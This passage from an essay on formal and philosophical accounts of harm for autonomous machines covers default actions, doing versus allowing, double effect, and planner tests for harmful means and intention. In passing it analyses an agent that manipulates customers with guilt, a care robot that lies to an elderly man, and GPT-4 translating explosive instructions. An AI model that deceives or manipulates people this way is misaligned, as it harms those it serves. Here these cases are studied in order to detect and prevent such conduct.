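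This seems the right verdict on the officer, and lowering $d$ would not produce it, because a $d$ low enough to clear him would also clear the sharpshooter who killed the soldier. But Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives the wrong answer for the drone. To correct it, they use a second version that follows only some of the causal paths from the act to the outcome, and the person asking the question has to choose the paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this makes it too easy to tailor the result. Their own test needs no such choice, but it is hard to compute. They expect it to be practical for models with few variables, and most models of a busy street would have too many.

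### Who sets the default

Suppose another driver hits a cyclist and speeds off. The courier comes past a minute later, detects her lying in the road and continues to its destination. She dies, though she would have lived if the courier had stopped and called an ambulance. Let $U$ again be 1 for life and 0 for death. The courier's harm is 0 if the default action is to drive on, because that is what it did, and 1 if the default is to stop. The facts are the same in both calculations, and only the choice of default differs.

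Richens and colleagues accept this consequence. They compare a passer-by, who owes a patient no care and so fails to benefit him, with a doctor, who harms him by neglecting to give the standard treatment. Duties affect the result only through the choice of default, because the formula has no term for them.

A default level of wellbeing, $d$, causes more trouble here. The driver who hit the cyclist plainly harmed her, so $d$ must be higher than the value of being dead. But then the courier harmed her too, because she ended up below $d$ and would have lived if it had stopped. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection with the example of a robbery that a gift of golf clubs would have prevented. With one default level for each person, it is hard to blame the attacker without also blaming everyone who could have helped.

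Their own approach avoids this by giving each agent its own default, but somebody has to choose that default. Beckers and colleagues warn against choosing whatever the machine normally does. They give the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable act, so the prescription should be compared with giving no drug. The reply is fair, but it means that a manufacturer who may choose the default can make its machine's usual conduct harmless by definition. Engineers face a similar choice when they penalise side effects, and for vehicles they sometimes make stopping the default.

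### Doing harm and allowing it

Calling the courier's conduct a failure to help does not excuse it. Whether it is easier to justify than hitting the cyclist depends on the moral difference between doing and allowing harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025) surveys. Philippa Foot distinguished the two by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. In her account, people do harm when they start the sequence or keep it going, and they allow harm when they remove a barrier to it or fail to step in. The driver who hit the cyclist started the sequence, and the courier failed to stop it. This distinction does not depend on whether anyone intended her death.

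An agent can do harm, rather than merely allow it, by doing nothing. Warren Quinn imagined a passenger on a train, on his way to save some drowning people, who sees someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but lets it run on to reach them. Quinn holds that the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train is serving his purpose. By the same reasoning, an autonomous courier that detects a pedestrian ahead, keeps its speed and hits them does harm, even if its software records "no change" as taking no action.

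Quinn defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm by arguing that people's bodies belong to them. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why protection against injury should come before a claim to be rescued. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that people need protection both from harm that others inflict and from unlimited demands to use their bodies and belongings for others' sake, so morality must forbid doing harm and sometimes permit allowing it. This permission is harder to extend to an autonomous delivery van, which has no life of its own, although its owner can still object to losing the use of it.

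Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they see no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it when the result is the same. James Rachels supported this position with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels argues that Jones behaves as badly as Smith, so killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Jonathan Bennett explains why people think killing is worse: avoiding it is usually easy, while saving someone often requires sacrifice.

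The bath cases are persuasive about Jones's character, but they prove less than Rachels wanted. Quinn replies that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and neither man has any justification. Frances Kamm defends the distinction more directly. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track where there are five others. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, she should be indifferent between turning the trolley and leaving it alone. Kamm thinks she clearly must leave it alone. A consequentialist can reject that intuition, but few people will find it easy to give up.

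Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it affects which route the courier should take to deliver the blood. Taking route A instead of route C adds about 1 in 10,000 to the chance that the courier injures a pedestrian. Suppose the extra twelve minutes on route C add 5 in 10,000 to the patient's chance of an equally serious injury. A consequentialist would choose route A. Someone who thinks doing harm needs ten times as much justification as allowing it would choose route C, leaving the patient with the larger risk. The question matters much less for the injured cyclist. Calling an ambulance takes the courier a few seconds, so even someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it can think the courier must call.

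### Consent, rights and small losses

Neither formal account treats consent separately. If the courier drives over a lawn, the damage is the same whether the owner let it cross or was out at work, but she has a complaint only in the second case. For Quinn, the right against harm is a right to have a say, so it doesn't protect someone who wants the harm done. A planner could leave out losses that people have agreed to bear if it had information about who had agreed to what. The pedestrians on route A haven't agreed to any, and the courier has no practical way to ask them.

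People can also have a complaint without being worse off. If Hal takes Carla's insulin and replaces it before she needs any, he has entered her house without permission but has not reduced her welfare. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. On many plausible views she wrongs him, but it is much less clear that she harms him. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a positive expected harm before such a trip and zero harm after it if nobody gets hurt. The false murder tip in Philadelphia landed in a spam folder and seems to have left nobody measurably worse off, but the police had good reason to object to it.

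Small losses spread over many people are hard to weigh. If 36,000 residents each lose one second of sleep to the courier's horn, the total is ten hours. A planner that adds up losses will break one person's leg rather than sound the horn if enough people are affected, but one that ignores any loss under a minute will let the fleet sound its horns all night. Beckers and colleagues argue that summing individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, is not always appropriate, and they discuss alternatives in a companion paper.

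Some harms are too small to detect in a single act. The exhaust from one van trip may have no measurable effect on anyone's lungs, so a test applied to each trip separately may find no harm, however many vans there are. To detect the harm, the operator would have to compare a year of the whole fleet's trips with a year in which the fleet stayed in the depot.

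## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The car that soaks pedestrians harms them as a side effect, because it would arrive just as soon on an empty street. The agent that sends customers guilt-laden messages needs them to feel guilty for the messages to work, so it harms them as a means. Measuring only how much worse off people end up does not capture this difference. Many philosophers think the difference matters a great deal, because harming someone as a means takes more justification than causing the same harm as a side effect.

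The doctrine of double effect turns this idea into a set of conditions. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. Versions differ, but most of them permit an act with both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is not wrong in itself, apart from its effects;
2. the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
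3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The fourth condition is proportionality, which has its own long history in the law of war. Only this condition could distinguish between the courier's three routes. Hitting a pedestrian would not help the courier arrive by any route, so all three satisfy the other conditions, and choosing between A and C requires weighing time against risk. The second and third conditions matter when the harm would help a machine achieve its goal.

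### The tram, the footbridge and the loop

In "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967), Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer onto another track. Five men are working on the track ahead and one on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and wants a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, five people would live and one would die, but most people think that the driver should turn and the judge should refuse. The doctrine of double effect explains this by distinguishing harm as a side effect from harm as a means. The driver would still save the five if the man on the other track jumped clear, whereas the judge's plan fails if the innocent man escapes.

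Foot preferred another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so he should injure as few as possible, but the judge would be injuring one man to help five others. She supported this with the case of a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect and the numbers are the same as in the tram case, yet Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the same verdict in 1985. If Foot and Thomson are right, the doctrine has to be combined with the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which a defender can accept.

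Thomson gave the decision to bystanders instead of the driver. In "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem" (1976), someone on a footbridge can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a heavy man onto the track, where his body will stop it. In "The Trolley Problem" (1985), someone beside the track can throw a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead of five. Neither bystander would injure the five by doing nothing, so Foot's distinction seems to forbid both the push and the switch. Most people think only the push is wrong, which is also what the doctrine of double effect implies.

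"The Trolley Problem" also contains a harder case for the doctrine. The side track curves round and rejoins the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from the other direction if the one person's body did not stop it. Throwing the switch saves the five only because the trolley hits him, as in the footbridge case. Thomson thought that a little extra track could not make a major moral difference. If she was right, the third condition is too strict.

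A defender of double effect can reply that switching in the loop case is wrong after all. Frances Kamm instead distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because it will occur. In what she calls the doctrine of triple effect, the person at the switch turns the trolley to get it away from the five, but would not do so if it were going to come round and kill them anyway. The person therefore acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction is sound, and it is especially hard to build into a machine. A planner that searches for any sequence of actions that leaves the five alive would find the loop and footbridge solutions in the same way.

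Survey evidence suggests that the difference between means and side effect influences people's judgments, but less than the footbridge case alone would suggest. In 2007, Marc Hauser and colleagues put several trolley cases to a large online sample. About 85% approved of switching the trolley in the simple case, and about 12% approved of pushing the man off the footbridge. In the loop case, 56% approved when the man's body would stop the trolley, and 72% approved when a heavy object behind him would stop it. These two versions differ mainly in whether the man's body is the means, and their approval rates differ by 16 percentage points. The much larger gap between the switch and footbridge cases must have other causes too, perhaps including a dislike of pushing someone by hand.

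### Using people and the problem of closeness

The third condition also depends on how finely one describes the plan. Foot imagined that a fat man leading a party of cave explorers gets stuck in the only exit while floodwater rises behind him. The others could blow him up with a stick of dynamite and claim that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought this ridiculous, because blowing someone up is too close to killing him for anyone to intend the first without the second.

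The doctrine of double effect treats harm intended as a means as harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect, but there is no widely accepted measure of how close a harm must be to the means to count as intended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a bomber attacks civilians to break an enemy's morale. He needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead until the war ends. His plan would work just as well if they could come back to life afterwards, so strictly speaking he does not need their deaths. Similarly, someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram needs only a heavy body on the track. If a harm counts as a side effect whenever we can imagine the plan working without it, the doctrine forbids almost nothing. But treating every certain consequence as intended would condemn a driver who steers the tram away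 from five people and towards one.

In "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989), Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem that agents can deny intending the deaths they cause. He used the term harmful direct agency for cases where an agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement furthers his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. He held that such acts need more justification than other harmful acts. The agent need not intend the harm itself. A terror bomber intends the explosion to strike civilians, and someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley intends the trolley to strike him, so both acts qualify even if the agents deny intending the deaths.

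Quinn also distinguished using people from removing them as obstacles. The man on the footbridge is useful to whoever pushes him, whereas the explorers would be better off if the man in the cave had never come. Quinn thought using people was harder to justify. A machine might do either, by blocking a door with someone's body or by shoving a person standing in its way.

Quinn bases his objection to direct agency, like his defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, on the victim's right to a say, in this case over being used for someone else's purpose. The restatement covers a wide range of cases, however. Suppose the courier follows a cyclist closely through fog because her rear light shows where the road goes. She notices the courier, takes fright and falls. The courier involved her deliberately, and her involvement contributed to the injury, but its conduct looks more like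 ordinary dangerous driving than like pushing someone off a bridge. Quinn's condition can still allow the act if the justification is strong enough, so the example shows only that direct agency varies greatly in seriousness.

### Does intention make an act wrong?

T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that double effect confuses a judgment about the agent with a judgment about the act. When someone decides whether the reasons for an act justify the harm it does to others, her own intentions are not normally among those reasons. They matter a great deal, though, when someone later judges how she reached her decision. A doctor might give a dying patient the morphine she needs for her pain while hoping it kills her so that he can inherit from her. His attitude is appalling, but nobody would tell him to leave her in pain. Thomson had made a similar point about a pilot who asks whether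 he may bomb a target near a hospital. It would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he will intend when he releases the bombs.

Scanlon holds that bombing civilians to frighten a population is wrong because the special permission to kill in war covers the destruction of military targets, and frightening civilians does not destroy one. The bomber's intention shows that he lacks a justification, but it is not what makes the act wrong.

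William FitzPatrick replied to this kind of criticism by removing the agent's private thoughts from the doctrine. In his version, an act is permissible if some good end could justify it without the harm serving as a means to that end. Pain relief justifies giving the morphine, whatever the doctor hopes. In the footbridge case, every justification for the push depends on the trolley hitting the man, so kind motives would not make it permissible.

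Thomas Nagel defended the importance of intention itself in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that someone who aims at a harm, even as a means, lets it guide their conduct. The person pushing a man off the footbridge has to push harder if he grabs the railing, whereas the person at the switch has no reason to stop the man on the side track from running away. Nagel's argument explains what is distinctive about intending harm, but Scanlon could accept all of it and still call it a criticism of how someone acts.

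The dispute matters less in practice for a machine that plans explicitly. Its plan exists before it acts, so an engineer can check how the plan is supposed to reach the goal without speculating about hidden mental states. This is the information needed to apply FitzPatrick's version. Nagel's version could be tested by moving the person out of the way and seeing whether the machine changes course to hit them.

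### Deleting the harm from the plan

To apply the doctrine of double effect to a machine, engineers don't have to settle whether it has intentions as people do, but they need something in the machine that can play the same role. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that the objective function is not enough. A machine may assign a high value to an outcome but never pursue it because success is too unlikely, much as most people would like a million dollars but do not plan on winning it.

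Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine of double effect. They suppose that two such systems could share a utility function, which is doubtful because a liking for killing dogs would normally be reflected in it. Their practical conclusion is more secure: an inspector checking a machine for double effect needs access to what it intends and what it treats as forbidden. An inspector who sees only the machine's sensor data and actions could ask what it intends, but would have to trust the answer.

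With an explicit plan, there is a direct way to find out whether a harm is a means. The engineer lists everything that each action changes, strikes out the harm, leaves the actions and their other effects in place, and runs the plan again in the model. If the plan still reaches the goal, the harm was a side effect. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give a precise version. Let $\pi$ be the plan, $G$ the goal and $H$ the harm, and let $\pi_{-H}$ be the plan with $H$ deleted from the effects of some of its actions. Then

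$$H \text{ is a means to } G \quad\text{if}\quad \pi \text{ reaches } G \ \text{ and some } \pi_{-H} \text{ does not.}$$

The word "some" is there because a plan may produce the same effect more than once. Suppose a plan includes pressing a light switch twice. Deleting both presses doesn't change the light's final state, so the presses appear to do nothing, but deleting only one does change it.

To apply the test, suppose a delivery cart with no brakes is heading for five people. In the first case, its software can steer it onto another path, where it will hit one person. In the second, there is no other path, but the software can steer the cart into one person standing beside its course, and the impact will stop it before it reaches the five. Both plans kill one person and save five.

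| Change to the plan | Cart that swerves | Cart that needs the impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five live | Five live |
| Delete the collision | Five live, so it is a side effect | Five die, so it is a means |
| Delete only the death | Five live, so it is a side effect | Five live, so it is a side effect |

The second row shows the distinction that the doctrine of double effect depends on. In the first case, the five are safe because the cart has left their path, which it would have done even if the person had not been there. In the second, the cart kills the five unless it hits someone else first.

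The third row brings back the problem of closeness. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate facts, the death plays no part in stopping the cart, so the test classes it as a side effect even when the cart uses the person as a buffer. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's footbridge model avoids this problem because it uses a single fact, "dead on track", for both the man's position and his death. Deleting that fact also removes the obstacle, so the trolley kills the five and the push fails the test. If a modeller split the fact into "on track" and "dead", and attached the negative value only to "dead", the push would pass the same test. Their full version of double effect would still forbid the push, but only because they also label pushing as bad in itself.

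A programmer could therefore change the moral verdict while trying to make the model more detailed. Quinn's account suggests avoiding this by applying the test to what the machine does to the person, so that being struck by the cart counts as a harm whether or not the person dies. Somebody still has to judge which kinds of treatment to list as harms, but the list would be much the same for most machines that move among people.

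The test also takes a lot of computation in the worst case. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that checking a given plan for harmful means is co-NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. The check has to try different selections of effects, and if a harm occurs 30 times in a plan, there are more than a billion selections. This might be a problem for a software agent that sends thousands of messages, though not for a cart with one possible collision.

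### Other formal tests

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalized the doctrine of double effect in a logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends. To test whether a harm is a means, they remove the affected person from the model rather than the harm. They tried this on two trolley cases, each with two people to save and one at risk. Without the third person, switching the trolley to another track still saves the two, but pushing doesn't, because there is nobody to push in front of the trolley. Their program therefore permitted the switch and rejected the push. Each model had fewer than 40 formulas, and the simulations took about a second.

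Removing the whole person avoids the need to separate the collision from the death, but it can remove too much. Suppose a woman is holding open a gate, and the runaway cart can escape through it only by hitting her. Without her the gate would be shut and the five would die, so the test counts her death as a means of saving them. But only her holding the gate helps, and the plan would work better if she jumped aside at the last moment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt. They also leave out a fifth condition they consider important, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires hypothetical reasoning that is hard to automate.

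*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that checks an action against several ethical principles. Its treatment of double effect builds on *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas* (Bentzen, 2016), which determines whether an action is permitted by checking whether a certain formula is true. In HERA, a programmer draws up a network of causes and effects, gives each effect a value and lists what the agent intends by each action. The library then checks whether any bad effect is a necessary cause of a good one.

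In one of its examples, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he believes it and exercises. HERA assigns his false belief a value of −1 and his health a value of +5, so a principle that only adds up values permits the lie. The principle of double effect forbids it because the man exercises only as a result of the false belief. The case of the customer-retention agent has the same structure.

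HERA's verdict is less comfortable in the case of an overloaded boat that will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. HERA permits this under double effect because the man would have died anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as causing his death. This reasoning resembles the counterfactual account of harm and has the same problem with pre-emption. If one changes the model so that he would have survived the sinking, the throw does cause his death, but HERA's conditions still permit it. In the model, the boat stays afloat because he is no longer in it, whether or not he dies, so his death counts as a side effect. The sum of values is also positive, since three people are saved and one dies. Few defenders of double effect would accept this verdict, which results from the same separation of facts as in the third row of the cart table.

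None of these three systems handles the uncertainty of a courier's journey. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalization cannot represent uncertainty, and HERA represents uncertainty about which outcomes are good but not about which will happen. The test would have to be extended to cover a cart that has a one in three chance of stopping when it hits someone.

### Inferring intention from choices

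Other researchers infer an agent's intentions from its choices. In "Inference of Intent and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making" (2015), Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled how people do this when they judge trolley cases. In their model, an observer assumes that the agent chooses roughly rationally, infers what the agent must want, and identifies the intended outcomes by comparing the choice with what the agent would have done otherwise. For example, someone who diverts a trolley from one stranger towards another has saved no lives on balance, so an observer may suspect a grudge. The model accounted for people's judgments of intention and permissibility across several cases, but this does not show whether those judgments are right.

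*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related definition of intention for AI systems. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed to follow from it. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to burn regardless.

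In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $U$ the agent's utility. Write $U_{O\leftarrow\pi}$ for the utility when outcome $O$ is fixed as it would have been under $\pi$. The agent intends $O$ if, for some alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[U_{O\leftarrow\pi}\right].$$

The full definition allows several outcomes to jointly give the agent its reason, and requires the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality. Without that requirement, one could add irrelevant side effects to the set and call them intended.

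Suppose the cart loses one point for each death. Both of its plans score −1, and going straight scores −5. When the cart swerves, if the one death were guaranteed even without the swerve, going straight would score −6, so the cart did not intend the death. When the plan depends on the impact, if the collision were guaranteed without any steering, it would stop the cart and going straight would score −1, the same as the plan, so the cart intended the collision. But if the person were instead guaranteed to die of a heart attack while the cart rolled on, going straight would score −6, so the definition does not count the death itself as intended. Closeness is as much of a problem for this test as for the deletion test.

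Ward and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to direct intention. Some legal definitions also include harms that the agent regards as almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up an aeroplane for the insurance. The wider definition is useful for assigning guilt, but it would not distinguish the two carts, because both are certain to hit someone.

Their definition has a behavioural version for systems whose workings nobody can read. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. They tried this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, this is evidence that it had intended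 to get the user to seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". It steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on, as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means.

A third example gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that the model had intended him to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognize what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, a risk that is hard to avoid when changing a prompt.

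These illustrations used a few prompts, so they do not show how reliable the method is. It could still help test an agent such as the one that pressures customers. A tester could tell the agent that a customer already feels guilty about leaving and see whether it stops sending the messages. If it stopped across many differently worded trials, that would suggest it had been using guilt as a means, which a list of forbidden phrases would not reveal.

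### Whether rules for people apply to programmed machines

Even a perfect test of machine intention would not settle whether a machine should obey the same principles as a person. Some philosophers hold that using people is wrong partly because of the attitude of whoever does it, and a machine cannot treat anyone with contempt. If attitude were the whole explanation, a robot on the footbridge might be allowed to push the man even though a human would not be. People could then make a wrongful act permissible by delegating it to a machine, which is hard to believe.

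Quinn's account avoids this result because it rests on the victim's claim not to be used. The man on the footbridge has that claim whether a person or a robot pushes him. Designers also have intentions. An engineer who programs a cart to steer into people when their bodies will stop it has decided to use whoever is there. The case is less clear for an engineer who builds a general planner that discovers the manoeuvre by itself, since she may never have thought of it. But once she knows that planners can find such plans, she has a reason to test for them before release.

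Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that participants were more likely to expect a robot than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more for failing to act. These expectations matter for public acceptance, but they do not establish what the robot should do.

Francis and Karhu argue that it can be right to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human in the same situation. Programming gives a machine a disposition, which may have effects even if the machine never acts on it. They imagine police robots that respond to any hostage-taking with lethal force, killing the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If everyone knew this, kidnappings might stop, so the program could be justified even though no human officer should order such an attack. The example depends on the threat working, because if even one kidnapper had not heard about the robots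 and took hostages, the robots would kill innocent people.

Their other argument concerns what programmers know. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, each harmless to a different patient and fatal to the other two. A drug reverses these effects, saving the two and killing the one who would have lived. Once the form is known, giving the drug means knowingly killing a particular healthy patient to save two others, which many people would reject. Before then, a programmer who sets a medical robot to give the drug reduces each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Francis and Karhu conclude that she may do so, because the decision is in every patient's interest at the time she makes it.

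Judging the cart's program by each person's chance of dying ignores the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Suppose six people are equally likely to occupy any of six positions, five in the cart's path and one off it. If the cart goes straight on, each person has a 5/6 chance of dying. If it swerves to avoid the five and hits the one, or steers into the one to stop itself, each has a 1/6 chance, so everyone has the same reason to want either of these last two programs. In practice, the chances would not be equal if the cart looked for bodies heavy enough to stop it, because the risk would fall on heavier people.

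Johann Frick proposed a test that would block many such arguments. If a procedure has several stages, each carried out by a person or a programmed substitute, the action at every stage must be justifiable to each person at that time. In his example, a doctor could start an automatic process that picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Each child might rationally prefer a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death to certain paralysis, but the process is still monstrous. Frick's explanation is that nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once the lottery had picked them.

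Francis and Karhu reply that only people need to justify what they do, so the question is whether the doctor may start the process. They change the example so that pressing a button immediately kills ten children at random, and doctors later study the bodies. None of the children would have minded their bodies being studied. No stage now requires killing a child whom the lottery has already picked, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong. They suggest that the real objection is to killing children in order to use their bodies. This answers Frick, but it also means that a bargain that is good for everyone in advance may not be enough to justify starting a machine that will use people as a means. Francis and Karhu claim only that such a bargain provides some justification, and they take no position on how far that justification extends.

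Francis and Karhu's view is harder to apply in practice when someone can override the machine. The programmer may be right to have the medical robot give the drug, but a nurse who later sees which patient the drug will kill seems to have good reason to stop the robot. They mainly respond by limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override. They also suggest that a fair procedure may bind people afterwards, as a lottery for scarce resources does even though its result is unequal. The limited claim would not cover a cart with a remote operator, who would have only seconds to decide whether the argument about fair procedures applied.

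## Weighing harm, forbidding it, or ranking it above the task

A test for harmful means does not help the courier choose between its three routes, because hitting a pedestrian would be a side effect on all of them. The courier still needs a rule for comparing that side effect with the delivery. Consequentialists weigh harm against benefit, and a planner can do the same by adding to the journey time a penalty for expected injuries. People who believe in inviolable rights forbid some ways of treating others regardless of the benefit, and an engineer can express that prohibition as a constraint. Others hold that avoiding serious harm matters more than any amount of a lesser good. A planner built on that view compares plans by harm first and uses the task only to break ties.

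### Weighing

Let $t(\pi)$ be the expected journey time of a policy in minutes, and $h(\pi)$ the expected number of people it injures. A planner that weighs harm minimises

$$t(\pi)+w\,h(\pi),$$

where $w$ is again the weight in minutes per injury. The courier's scores depend on it as follows, with the best in bold.

| Weight (minutes per injury) | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **11** | 14.1 | 22.01 |
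| 100,000 | 20 | **15** | 22.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 110 | 24 | **23** |

Routes A and B tie when the weight equals the four-minute difference between them divided by their difference in risk. That is 4/0.00009, or about 44,000 minutes, which is a month. Routes B and C tie at 8/0.000009, or about 889,000 minutes, which is twenty months. The courier takes A if the weight is under a month, B if it is between one month and twenty, and C if it is over twenty months.

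Route B is the right choice over a wide range of weights on harm, so a designer can defend it without an exact weight. A pedestrian whose injury takes three months to heal spends about 130,000 minutes recovering. The courier should take B if a minute of recovery is no worse than a minute spent waiting for a parcel, but should take C if it is seven times worse.

The weight also depends on the cargo. In the earlier blood example, twelve extra minutes added 5 in 10,000 to the patient's chance of an equally serious injury. If that danger rises steadily with delay, one injury to a pedestrian is as bad as 12/0.0005, or 24,000, minutes of delay, which favours A. Someone who wants ten times as much justification for doing harm as for allowing it would use 240,000 minutes, which favours B over A and C. People who are not consequentialists can therefore weigh harms too, and the law of war includes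 a version of this weighing in its ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

With a weight on harm, the planner can always reach a decision, and every reduction in risk improves a plan's score. But as with the courier's horn, trivial effects can add up to justify a serious harm. If one injury counts the same as 100,000 minutes of delivery time, saving one second on each of six million deliveries offsets putting one pedestrian in hospital.

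### Forbidding

Robert Nozick defended prohibitions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise the total number of rights violations, with the view that rights are side constraints on what each person may do. Course notes on Nozick from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff in much the same position as Foot's judge. If his goal is to minimise violations, he should frame the innocent man to prevent worse violations by the mob, but he may not do so if the man's rights are a side constraint.

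Nozick's reason for side constraints was that people are separate. He objects that using someone for other people's ends fails to respect the fact that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022). The six million customers gain their seconds, but the injured pedestrian gets nothing in return. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The objection is a good one, because the separateness of persons is a reason not to trade freely between them, but showing that no benefit could ever be large enough to justify harming someone would take a further argument. Nozick himself hesitated, in a footnote, over whether side constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

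The usual way to give a planner a limit on harm is a constrained Markov decision process. It looks for the policy with the best expected reward among those whose expected harm stays below a cap, $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\pi)\le c.$$

With a cap of 1 in 100,000, the courier may use B or C, and takes B because it is faster. With a cap of 1 in 1,000,000 and a deadline of 20 minutes, it has no permitted route, since only C is safe enough and it takes 22 minutes. A developer has to decide in advance whether the courier should then arrive late, accept more risk or refuse the job, because the mathematics does not determine this.

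A cap differs from Nozick's side constraints because it allows the machine to do some harm, and it permits trades that he would reject. Suppose a manoeuvre would certainly injure one person now but prevent the same machine from injuring five people later. The manoeuvre reduces the expected total harm, so it can bring a plan under the cap. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, says that refusing such trades is characteristic of deontology, the family of moral theories that includes Nozick's. The paper's example is that one should not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. An engineer who wanted a side constraint would delete the forbidden action from the planner's options, whatever its effect on the total.

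Svegliato and colleagues' ethically compliant planners can use either form. Each planner maximises the ordinary task reward, but only over policies that satisfy a moral principle, which is a yes-or-no test applied to a whole policy. One principle rules out any policy that could enter a state the designer has listed as hazardous or inconsiderate. Another assigns penalties for neglecting duties and caps the expected total at a chosen tolerance, as in a constrained Markov decision process. A third requires the machine to act as moral exemplars have acted. Svegliato and colleagues measured the "price of morality", the reward a compliant car loses relative to the amoral one. In their simulated town, compliant cars took longer to complete their journeys, and a higher tolerance reduced the loss. The simulation shows that the method works on a small map with known probabilities. The designer must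 still choose the states and duties, and the simulation does not test whether those choices are right.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes applying the constraints while the machine is running. Its enforcement process steers the system to stay within "ethics-respectful" regions of the space of possible states. These regions come from SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Developers can change the rules as the system evolves. A city could, for example, add a rule about school hours without anyone rewriting the courier's objective function. Enforcement can protect people only from conduct that the rules describe, as with the instructions that allowed the Philadelphia tip.

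### A cap for each trip or for the whole fleet

Over a million trips, the three routes lead to 100, 10 and 1 expected injuries. A cap of 1 in 100,000 on each trip rules out the first route entirely, while a cap of 10 expected injuries on the whole million allows it on some trips if enough of the others take the third.

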